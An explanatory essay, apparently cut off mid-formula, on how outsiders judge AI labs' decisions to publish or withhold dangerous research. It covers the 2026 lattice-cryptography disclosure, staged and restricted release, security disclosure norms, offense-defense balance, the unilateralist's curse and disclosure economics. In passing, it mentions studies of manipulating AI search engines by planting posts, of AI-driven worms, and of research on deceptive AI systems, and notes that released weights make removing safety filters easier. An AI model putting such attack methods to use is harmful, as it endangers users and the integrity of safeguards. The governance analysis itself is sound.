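# How observers interpret decisions to publish or withhold dangerous AI research

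## What is being decided and what outsiders can see

Researchers sometimes discover things that others could use to do harm, such as a change that makes a virus spread more easily or a flaw in software that millions of people run. They then have to decide who should learn of the discovery, in how much detail, and when. Nuclear physicists, biologists and computer security researchers have argued about such decisions for decades, while the argument in artificial intelligence dates mostly from the late 2010s. In every field, the people who judge the decision afterwards usually know less than the people who made it.

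Observers can judge the same decision very differently. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its findings on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Rumours of a catastrophic break spread before the company published on November 30. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, then found no practical break of the standards in use. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) praised the panel and argued that the public had mistaken orderly coordination for a sign of disaster. *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything* (Walsh, 2026) called the conduct of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI "nefarious".

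Knodel and Walsh both say that the findings left present-day encryption intact, and both complain of a week of needless alarm. Knodel mostly blames commentators who would not wait for the disclosure, while Walsh blames the companies, saying their vague warnings took up time that security staff needed for other work.

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. A standard example is an attack on an encryption method, which is useful to both designers and thieves. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, adds that the people who use a result may have quite different aims from those who produced it, so a researcher's good intentions are no guide to what others will do.

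An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) deliberately sets aside the harm that falsehoods cause. Walsh's complaint about scaremongering concerns exaggeration, so it does not describe an information hazard.

An observer is anyone who judges the decision from outside. Private information is what the decision-maker knows and the observer does not, such as test results, threat reports or advice. In the lattice case, this would include any advice the cryptographers gave before publication and anything Anthropic's staff expected the publicity to bring.

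### Between silence and full publication

People often describe the choice as "publish or withhold", but researchers have many more options than two.

A company can finish training an AI system without announcing it, so that only a select group inside the company knows it exists (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Nobody can count such cases reliably. In *Software Vulnerabilities*, Cencini, Yu and Chan (2005) cite an estimate that finders keep secret up to 17.3 percent of the software flaws they discover, but concede that the real figure is uncertain.

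Researchers can announce that a result exists but withhold its content. Anthropic and OpenAI did this on December 5, 2026, with cryptographic weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that these are distinct from the published lattice work. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the companies named no affected algorithm and said they would not publish their methods. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, began doing something similar routinely in 2025. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the product, its maker and the disclosure deadline, but give no technical details.

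Another option is to share the result only with those it affects, such as the company that has to fix its program. Researchers can also publish a paper but leave out the parts that are easiest to misuse. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) presents withholding code or training data as a middle way. In the same article, several experts recommended the model of computer security to the field at large.

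Staged release means releasing weaker versions or parts of a result first and the rest later, if no serious harm appears. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. Stages can also be different kinds of access. One developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested releasing the research paper first, then letting people use the system online, and releasing the model itself last. A leak can disrupt the plan. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the model leaked 12 days later.

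Restricted access means letting selected people use or see a result that is not public. The developer of an AI model can keep it on its own servers, watch what users do and cut off those who break the rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this "structured access". Control is much weaker once selected users can download the model, because they can pass it on. A chatbot can also be open to everyone even though nobody outside the company can inspect the model behind it.

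Finally, researchers can publish everything. The collective EleutherAI did this with its language models GPT-Neo and GPT-J, including the text it trained them on. A team that at first withholds its work can still publish everything later, but it cannot undo full publication.

### The parts of a result

A machine learning result also has several parts, and the developer can decide separately whether to release each one. The parts are the paper describing the method and findings, the code, the training data, and the model weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking permission, and can more easily weaken or remove safety controls such as content filters.

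These pieces do not substitute for one another. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) observes that having the data is not the same as having the source code, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that the risks and benefits of a release depend on which combination of pieces it includes. Hagendorff ranks the pieces by how much they help an outsider, from an idea alone through pseudocode and a detailed paper to trained models, source code and a ready-made product. Someone trying to copy the work needs more skill when the researchers share less.

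Some of the materials that help observers check a safety claim also help others copy the system. Solaiman lists training data and evaluation results among the materials for studying risk, and the technical paper and training code among those for replication, but notes that reproducing the same model also requires the training data. Withholding the data therefore makes the model harder to audit as well as harder to copy, whatever the developer's reason.

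The existence of a result is also information, and revealing it can matter. Bostrom gives the example of the nuclear bomb. Once someone demonstrates that a bomb is possible, others know that the effort can succeed. He also warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Willis is less worried about software, where everybody already assumes that flaws exist and learns little from hearing of another. Both can be right, because an announcement reveals more when it is more surprising, and a weakness in the mathematics of encryption is more surprising than a bug in a phone's driver.

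### Different fields, different defaults

Machine learning researchers mostly favor openness by default. In October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned because institutions had to pay $1,050 a year for unrestricted access to its articles. Jordan (2001) circulated their letter in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, supported a free journal. They were objecting to price, not danger, but their letter expressed an expectation of openness that still holds. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, explains that researchers share advances so that others can evaluate them and the whole field can move forward.

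The expectation of openness has limits. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, encourages authors to release code and data but lets them answer "no", and reviewers may not reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, according to the conference checklist reproduced in *Beyond Disclosure* (2026). NeurIPS also asks what safeguards accompany data or models with a high risk of misuse, in a checklist item reproduced in *Rollout Cards* (2026). Large companies have moved further from openness than conferences. Solaiman compared releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that these companies increasingly closed or limited access to their most powerful language models after GPT-2.

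Computer security reached its default through more conflict. Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, recalls that in the early years, people who found a flaw quietly told the vendor, the company that made the software. From 1988 they could also tell CERT, a clearinghouse that verified reports and published them once a fix was ready. Since nothing became public without a fix, vendors had little reason to hurry, and some threatened the researchers instead. Frustrated researchers began to publish flaws in full, which put pressure on vendors but also gave attackers instructions.

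A compromise was forming by 2000. CERT/CC (2000), as the clearinghouse was by then called, announced that it would tell vendors about flaws first and the public 45 days later, normally whether or not a fix existed, and that it would not distribute working attack code. The following year computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, blamed researchers who had published step-by-step instructions. Some worms reused the published code down to the file names. Schneier pointed out that Culp had an interest in the matter because he ran Microsoft's security response centre, and argued that vendors would dismiss a flaw as theoretical if nobody published the details. The two men agreed that the vendor should hear first and that nobody should hand out easy-to-use attack tools, but they disagreed about how much detail to publish and what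 would make vendors act.

Most security researchers today work within some version of that compromise. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to issue a fix, and the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix appears. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team normally publishes the details anyway. Official advice also favours limits on secrecy. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently.

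Biology differs because officials can intervene before there is anything to publish. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaced an earlier policy on dual-use research in July 2026, bars federal funding for the work the government considers most dangerous.

An observer who applies one field's default on publishing to another field will misread decisions there. Colleagues expect a machine learning researcher to explain withholding code, whereas in security they expect an explanation from a researcher who publishes a vulnerability immediately without telling the vendor.

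### What each observer can see

People have different degrees of access to private information, so they don't divide neatly into insiders and outsiders. In November 2026, several cryptographers had Anthropic's actual findings, while *Nature* readers had a story speculating about a breakthrough and social media users had a cryptic post linking to the review panel's new website. This is roughly the usual pattern, though individual cases may differ.

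| Observer | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Expert consulted in confidence | The technical result, or much of it | Other advice the researchers received; their commercial plans |
| Maker of an affected product | The full report on its own product | Who else knows about the flaw |
| Government official | What the researchers report, plus intelligence on possible attackers | Tests the researchers did not report |
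| Peer in the same field | The published parts, with the skill to judge them | The withheld parts and the discussion behind withholding them |
| Rival company | The published parts, plus its own unpublished work | The other company's tests and internal debate |
| Journalist | Public statements, leaks and comments from experts | Often, whether those experts have seen the result |
| Member of the public | News reports and official announcements | Nearly all of the technical evidence |

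Experts who have read a result in confidence may not be free to discuss it, so early commentary tends to come from people who know less. Rivals may understand the result better than any journalist, but they may also gain from discrediting it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of keeping the behaviour of capable systems compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and only one person read it, but it suggests that even readers of published safety research often have to take the central result on trust.

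The decision-makers also have incomplete information, because they seldom know whether someone else has already made the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses, and a less scrupulous group might have done so too.

### Three judgements and two errors

People who call a disclosure "responsible" or "irresponsible" may mean different things. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* rejects the word "responsible" as too vague because it shifts attention from solving the problem to who is good and who is bad.

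Whether a decision was right depends on how its effects compare with those of the alternatives. To judge that, an observer needs to know how dangerous the result was and what would have happened if the researchers had chosen differently, but the researchers are often withholding this information.

Whether the decision was made carefully depends on what the researchers knew at the time and what they did with that knowledge. For example, they may have consulted people who were free to disagree, or set a date for reconsidering. Outsiders can sometimes check this without seeing the withheld material. Navaie proposes that researchers who withhold something publish a log entry stating what kind of material they held back, when they will review the restriction and who approved it.

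Whether the motive was good depends on what the researchers wanted, which is often a mix of things. Cencini and colleagues list several reasons people disclose software flaws, including making vendors fix them, building a reputation, winning customers, dislike of a particular company and intellectual pleasure.

Whether a decision was right, whether the team was careful and what motivated it are separate questions. A wrong choice doesn't prove that a team was careless, because its evidence may have been misleading, and a careless team may choose correctly by luck. Schneier was tired of companies that publicised flaws to sell their own products, but he added that a selfish motive "does not mean that the information is bad". In the lattice dispute, wasted staff time is evidence of the publicity's effects but does not establish that anyone intended the waste. The private consultation that Knodel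 describes is evidence of care, but Anthropic may also have wanted the attention.

An observer can err by condemning a careful decision, which gives the next team a reason to say nothing, or by excusing a careless or self-serving one. A company may overstate a risk to justify secrecy that serves its own interests, which Crootof calls the "pretext problem." More suspicious observers are less likely to be fooled but more likely to condemn unfairly.

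Sometimes an observer has almost no evidence to judge by. Schneier reports that in 2001 the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's HDCP system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the break as theoretical and maintained that the system was secure. A prospective customer could not test either claim and could only decide whether to trust Ferguson or Intel.

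## How researchers decide what to release

Before a team decides how much of a possibly dangerous result to publish, it needs to work out who could misuse the result and how much it would add to what they already have. It also needs to consider whether defenders could act on the result, how fast they could do so, and how soon somebody else will find it. The answers help the team choose a form of release. It must then decide who should check its reasoning and what to tell the public.

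*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how people can manipulate AI search engines by planting posts for the engines to cite. It gives three reasons for publishing: companies already sell services of this kind, defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, and nobody could otherwise judge how serious the problem is. The researchers withheld the templates for generating the posts. An outsider can check the first reason by looking for the companies, but the second is much harder to check because it is a judgement about who gains more.

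### Who gains from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares what a publication gives attackers with what it gives defenders. Some attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway or learned it from each other, so publication gives them little. Others could not use it because they cannot understand the paper or lack the money, equipment or further knowledge an attack requires.

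Publication most helps people who could apply the result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Its limits depend on what the researchers release. Releasing ready-made attack code extends the zone down to people with very little skill. Publishing an insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have reached extends it up to highly capable attackers. Releasing model weights mostly helps people who cannot afford to train the model themselves.

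Researchers sometimes defend publication by saying that a hostile government could do the same work on its own. That may be true, but Shevlane and Dafoe reply that publication may significantly help the many other wrongdoers who have less talent and computing power.

Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, has drafted questions to help researchers consider who might want to misuse their work. The questions cover whether those people have the computing power, money, expertise and data to do so, and what it would cost them to adapt the system, for instance by training it further on different data. The consortium also asks researchers to imagine regretting publication a year later, and then to imagine regretting that they did not publish. The second exercise is useful because the harm done by withholding research is easy to overlook.

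Researchers also have to separate the danger of their own result from the danger of the whole field. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends that they focus on the capability their work adds and cite earlier papers for the general risks. A small technical advance usually needs only a short discussion of its risks. The paper makes an exception for small improvements to technologies with known harmful uses, because such an improvement could make the technology practical.

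### Whether defenders can use it

Disclosing a danger helps defenders if they didn't already know about it, an effective defence exists, and it is practical for them to put that defence in place. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find software flaws themselves, so secrecy offers less protection.

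Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with other kinds of knowledge:

| Knowledge | What defenders can do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program or website | Patch it | Usually little |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replace the master-key system | Cost, and someone has to visit each building |
| How to make a new virus | Look for a vaccine or treatment | Some viruses, such as HIV, have resisted vaccines |
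| How to enrich uranium | Very little | A centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker |
| How to imitate a person's voice | Warn people, or screen calls for artificial speech | People rely on voices to recognise each other, and screening may require surveillance |

The master-key case is also an example of a researcher carrying one field's habits into another. Matt Blaze, who published the method in 2003, came from computer security. He acknowledged that there was no simple, fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

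Many misuses of AI resemble the voice example. Criminals have already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is normally useful and which no company can fix with a software update. Detection software may help, but attackers can adapt to it. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a system that generates fake news, partly to help detect such text. When they used their detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many new examples. Publishing a detector can therefore help attackers evade detection.

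Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. They reasoned from examples and did not measure any harm. They deliberately left out benefits outside security, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a team could accept their analysis of a result and still have good reason to publish it.

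If an AI system finds a flaw in a program, the program's maker can patch it like any other flaw. But if researchers develop a general method for finding flaws faster than makers can fix them, patching is not enough, even though the method targets software. The argument therefore doesn't treat all AI research one way and all software another.

How quickly defenders can respond to a dangerous result matters as much as whether they can respond. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley) describes a dinner in March 2019 at which guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and had to decide whether to publish breakthroughs in areas such as video generation and the automated discovery of software flaws. One lesson was that withholding a result may only delay similar work elsewhere by months or years, so a panel should ask what defenders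 could do in that time. A delay helps more when a few central organisations can put the defence in place.

Someone also has to warn the people who would defend against the danger. Researchers who find a software flaw can tell the vendor. Partnership on AI points out that there is no equivalent of a vendor for a new way to make realistic fake video, because the weakness lies in human eyesight. Researchers could warn people who work on detecting fake video, but anyone can claim to do that work, and checking takes time. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) studied malicious programs that use AI to spread, and the researchers took their findings to several Canadian government bodies before releasing the paper.

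### Whether others will find it

A team that expects others to make the same discovery soon has less reason to keep it secret, but its estimate may be badly wrong. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

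Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard a common argument for publishing, that someone else will publish the work anyway. They do count the chance that attackers will make the discovery themselves, but when the concern is publication by other researchers, they want each researcher to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise every team could publish because it expected the others to, even if all of them would have preferred restraint.

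This is good advice when teams might be able to coordinate. It is less convincing when a rival's paper is due next week, since the team would give up the credit and protect nobody. An observer should therefore ask what evidence the team had that others were close.

### The unilateralist's curse

Sometimes several teams have the same result and any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that teams will then publish too often, even if every team wants what is best for everyone. The most optimistic team decides for all of them, and it is the one most likely to have underestimated the harm.

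Suppose that publishing a result would do more harm than good, and that each team has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. A single team holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If the teams judge independently, all *N* of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each team independently has a 10 percent chance of publishing wrongly, the chance that at least one of five teams does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. With ten teams it is 65 percent. This example assumes that no team is careless or selfish and that all are equally good at judging.

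The figures hold only if the teams make their mistakes independently, but real teams read the same papers and may consult the same experts. If all the teams always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrongful publication would stay at 10 percent, however many there were. If they shared only some of their errors, the chance for five teams would usually be between 10 and 41 percent. But teams that are all wrong for the same reason cannot correct each other.

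Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The simplest is for the teams to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is not always possible, because a team may not know who else has the result, and contacting other teams may spread the information it is worried about. Teams can also still disagree after sharing everything.

A team can instead become more cautious by itself. Its decision to publish changes the outcome only if every other team holds back, which would suggest that it is too optimistic. In one version of the model, both the true value of publishing and the teams' errors have a standard deviation of 1. A team on its own should publish whenever its estimate of the value is above zero. With two teams, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. Bostrom and colleagues admit that few researchers could put such numbers on a real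 decision, but a team should still be more certain before publishing when more teams could publish.

The third remedy is for each team to follow the group's decision even if it still disagrees. Teams can follow an existing law or institution, hold a vote, or, if they cannot communicate, try to imagine how a vote would turn out. In the example above, a majority of five independent teams would wrongly approve publication less than 1 percent of the time. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly decided by consensus to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

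Requiring every team's consent would lead researchers to withhold too much. Suppose a result is beneficial, and each of five teams independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If any team can block publication, the chance that at least one does is about 41 percent. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since one team's mistake suppresses a beneficial result instead of releasing a harmful one.

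The main objection to deferring to others is that it suppresses useful work. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, lists people who did good by acting against prevailing opinion, including Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already conform too much, because dissenters can lose funding and promotion, and that anyone who wants restraint should point to a specific harm.

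Bostrom and colleagues anticipated much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though the officials with access to them would probably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the rest, and that a fair vote might include people outside the group able to act. One reader of the forum essay adds that Ellsberg's case may not fit the model, which assumes that everyone wants the common good, because many of those officials had taken part in what the papers exposed.

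The essay is persuasive about deference as a general habit, but less so about dangerous technical details. It plays down the risk by saying that well-meaning people seldom spread weapons technology by themselves, but in the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive* magazine pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published the mechanism because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Researchers can take the objection seriously and still follow another reader's suggested motto, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," by consulting others before releasing something they cannot take back.

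### Matching the release to the danger

Once a team knows who might misuse its result, it can ask what those people lack. If they lack skill, withholding the code may be enough. If they lack money, the team should worry more about releasing the trained model. If they lack only the idea, even a short paper may reveal too much. Small differences in what is released can also matter. Partnership on AI notes that code for training a model on one processor is much less open to misuse than code that easily scales up to hundreds.

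The team also needs some way to end the restriction. It can announce a release date in advance, promise to reconsider on a certain date, or wait for an event, such as another group coming close to publishing. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suggest a version of the last option in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. The team would put a dated copy of its paper in a private, encrypted archive, with a note explaining why it held the paper back, and release both when somebody else publishes much the same finding. This protects the team's claim to have been first, which removes one reason to rush to publish.

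It is hard to choose which parts of a piece of research to withhold. Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical case in which a company carefully decides which parts of its work are safe to publish, and a student reconstructs the rest from the published parts.

Observers should also be careful about assuming that researchers who don't release their code are being cautious. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. Of these, 57 percent acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15 percent reported specific measures against misuse. In 43 percent, the researchers did not release their code and did not give security as the reason. They may have been cautious, or they may not have got round to releasing it.

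### Who reviews the choice

The researchers know the most about the result, but they also have the most to gain from publishing it. Most proposals therefore involve someone else in the decision to release it.

Partnership on AI made six recommendations in its 2021 paper. It asked individual researchers to report more about their work, including its purpose, its possible consequences and the computing power it needed, and to discuss those consequences regularly with colleagues. It asked research leaders to look at the risks early, when a team can still change its plans, and to praise people who point them out. It asked conferences and journals to have peer reviewers assess whether authors have thought seriously about the consequences, and to set up a separate review to decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish as it stands.

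The last two recommendations are separate because authors would learn to describe fewer risks if reviewers could reject a paper for the risks it described. Partnership on AI suggests that a separate panel with wider expertise should judge the danger and look for ways to publish safely before considering rejection. The paper acknowledges that reviews may be slow or become a formality, and that a team that passes one may wrongly believe it has thought of everything.

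Researchers broadly supported review before publication when the idea was still fairly new. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of it in September and October 2019. Among respondents, 59 percent agreed that research institutions should practise such review, 20 percent strongly and 39 percent somewhat. Still, 84 percent said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, though only 22 percent said the same of the trained model.

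It is easy to read too much into these answers. In the question, "review" meant a serious and informed discussion of the ethics of publishing, so a respondent could favour it without wanting anyone to withhold anything. The survey is also seven years old, and much more capable systems have appeared since.

Researchers disagreed when the choice was more specific. Leibowicz and colleagues polled 20 AI researchers after their exercise. Some thought openness was still best in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules. The sample was small and, as the organisers said, unscientific.

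In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) explain why researchers who share the same broad aims may still disagree. Some worry most about misuse, and others about a few rich companies and countries controlling the technology. They may also disagree about whether withholding works, since another group may release the same thing, and about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects them soon has a reason to practise caution on today's systems. Each disagreement calls for different evidence, so arguing about openness in general seldom settles them.

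Researchers who are concerned about misuse do not always try to prevent it. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of people who work on language technology, with 48 complete responses. Of the respondents, 77 percent said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, yet 31.8 percent took no steps to prevent misuse. Only 37.5 percent felt positive about their institution's support. People who answer a survey on this subject are probably more concerned about it than their colleagues, so the share of the whole field that takes no steps may be higher.

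In 2020, the NeurIPS conference took advice from ethics reviewers and rejected four papers on ethical grounds, as Zhang and colleagues recount. Some recent proposals would involve outsiders earlier. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sorts research on deceptive systems into levels of risk. At the level it calls high risk, researchers would have to register the project with a review body, obtain an external review before publication, and publish a defence alongside any new method of attack. Navaie proposes a four-level scale of disclosure and a procedure for ruling on information hazards. Because these are proposals, an observer should not criticise a team for breaking them as if they were accepted rules.

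Companies mostly review their own work. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, Google said in 2019 that it generally shares its research but first considers the scale of the benefits and harms, how unusual the work is and what could reduce the risk. Wasil and colleagues propose that every leading AI company set up a board with at least one member each from its technical safety, governance and security teams. They acknowledge that if a company's leaders are eager to publish, an employee on the board may fear retaliation for advising against it.

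Internal review can also serve purposes unrelated to public safety. In 2020, Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that Google had added an extra check for papers on "sensitive topics". Google explained on a page for staff that harmless-looking projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". A review that covers all four kinds of issue can protect the public, the company or both.

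Google DeepMind's recent policy appears to be mainly commercial. The company has introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often have to persuade several staff members that a paper is worth publishing, according to an extract from the *Financial Times* in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company has blocked some papers, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. The head of Iris.ai, a European AI start-up, complained in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that the rules would stifle innovation. This critic also has an interest in the policy, because smaller companies benefit from what larger ones publish. None of the three articles independently confirms the *Financial Times* report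 they all draw on, which was based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

### When the announcement is the hazard

A team that withholds its methods may still want to announce that it has found something. The announcement alone can encourage others to look for it, as in Bostrom's example of the nuclear bomb.

Suppose an attack on some system would be worth $10 million to a criminal group, and looking for one would cost $1 million. If the group thinks it has a 5 percent chance of success, the search is worth $500,000 on average, so the group does not look. Then a respected laboratory announces that such an attack exists. If the group now puts its chances at 30 percent, the search is worth $3 million, and the group starts looking. These numbers are invented, but an announcement with no technical content can prompt a search in this way. The effect is larger when the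 announcement also hints at where to look.

Staying silent about a danger also leaves people unable to prepare for it, and Partnership on AI observes that it is hard to find the right experts to help without revealing that there is a problem. A team can reduce this difficulty by approaching a few people in confidence first. When a team does publish, a detailed list of possible misuses could become a "roadmap" for criminals, so Partnership on AI suggests that authors could give reviewers the full discussion of risks and publish a shortened one.

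Announcements also affect rivals who have no wish to do harm. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a mathematical model in which competitors race to build a powerful technology and can go faster by taking less care. When they learn how capable their rivals are, those who are far apart compete less, while those who are close take less care. If even a small lead makes victory much more likely, the second effect is larger and publicity increases the risk of disaster. If a small lead matters less, publicity reduces that risk. An observer who says that a company fuelled a race by announcing a breakthrough is therefore assuming something about how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

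### The case for secrecy and the case for scrutiny

The simplest argument for secrecy is that publication is permanent, as Wasil and colleagues stress. They add that when everything is public, the least careful developers get the same help as the most careful. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI makes the problem worse by producing new knowledge quickly, and that unconditional openness may no longer work for some risks, such as biological ones. It favours giving researchers controlled access that the provider can revoke.

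Publication cannot be undone, which is a reason to delay it, but delay can also do permanent harm. If attackers find the same weakness in the meantime, defenders cannot get back the time they could have spent preparing. The argument for delay is strongest when attackers are unlikely to find the result soon and defenders could do little with it.

Openness has its own safety benefits. Outside researchers can find mistakes that the original team missed, including mistakes about how dangerous the result is. Shevlane and Dafoe have doubts about publication, but they accept that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account. Whittlestone and Ovadya think trusted institutions could preserve some of this accountability even when results stay secret, by making sure companies do not use fear of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

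Without such an institution, the public has to rely on the company's own account of its reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training method and other details, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". It did not say how much each reason counted.

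## What an outsider can infer from silence

OpenAI at least gave reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4. When a company gives none, outsiders have even less information. Economists have studied a simpler case, in which a seller says nothing about a product's quality. They first concluded that buyers should assume the worst, but that conclusion depends on conditions that dangerous research often doesn't meet.

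### Why silence can count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can state the number, say something vague but true such as "at least three", or say nothing. Lying is impossible, because buyers can count the apples later and hold the seller to the claim.

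Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and buyers at first treat an unlabelled box as average and pay for 50 apples.

1. Sellers with more than 50 apples lose money by staying silent, so they label their boxes.
2. Buyers realise that unlabelled boxes now hold 50 apples or fewer, about 25 on average, and they pay for 25.
3. Sellers with between 26 and 50 apples now do better by labelling their boxes too, and the average unlabelled box falls to about 12.
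4. The same thing happens again and again until only a seller with an empty box has no reason to speak.

Economists call this process unravelling, and it also happens with vague statements. If a seller says "at least six", buyers can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can report or conceal facts about a product but cannot falsify them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the salesman's many facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If an AI company ran thirty comparable safety tests and published five, a reader of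 its report has similar reason to suspect that the other twenty-five went no better than the weakest of the five.

The argument is strong when disclosure is easy and harmless and outsiders can check what the seller says. Grossman stated these limits explicitly. A doctor might need to give a patient four years of medical training to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody could easily check that. Similarly, when a company says its system is too dangerous to release, the full evidence may be hard to explain and the short version hard to verify.

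Milgrom pointed out another limit of his model, which assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know" and so can always tell when the salesman is hiding something. Outsiders seldom know enough about a laboratory to tell whether it is hiding something.

### When the sender cannot speak

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) gives two theories of why managers withhold information that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In one, investors do not know whether a silent manager has any information. Some silent managers have nothing to report, so investors can't treat all of them as the worst case, and some managers with bad news can avoid detection by staying silent.

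The same reasoning applies when senders have evidence but cannot show it. In the apple example, if a quarter of 1,200 sellers cannot label their boxes, whatever is inside, then 300 have to stay silent, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. Of the 900 who can label their boxes, the 300 with fewer than about 33 apples choose to stay silent, and their boxes hold about 17 on average. Buyers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they pay for 33 apples, the average across all 600 silent sellers. Unravelling stops there, because a seller with 32 apples now does better by staying silent.

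More generally, if a fraction *q* of sellers cannot disclose, buyers will value an unlabelled box at

100 × √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

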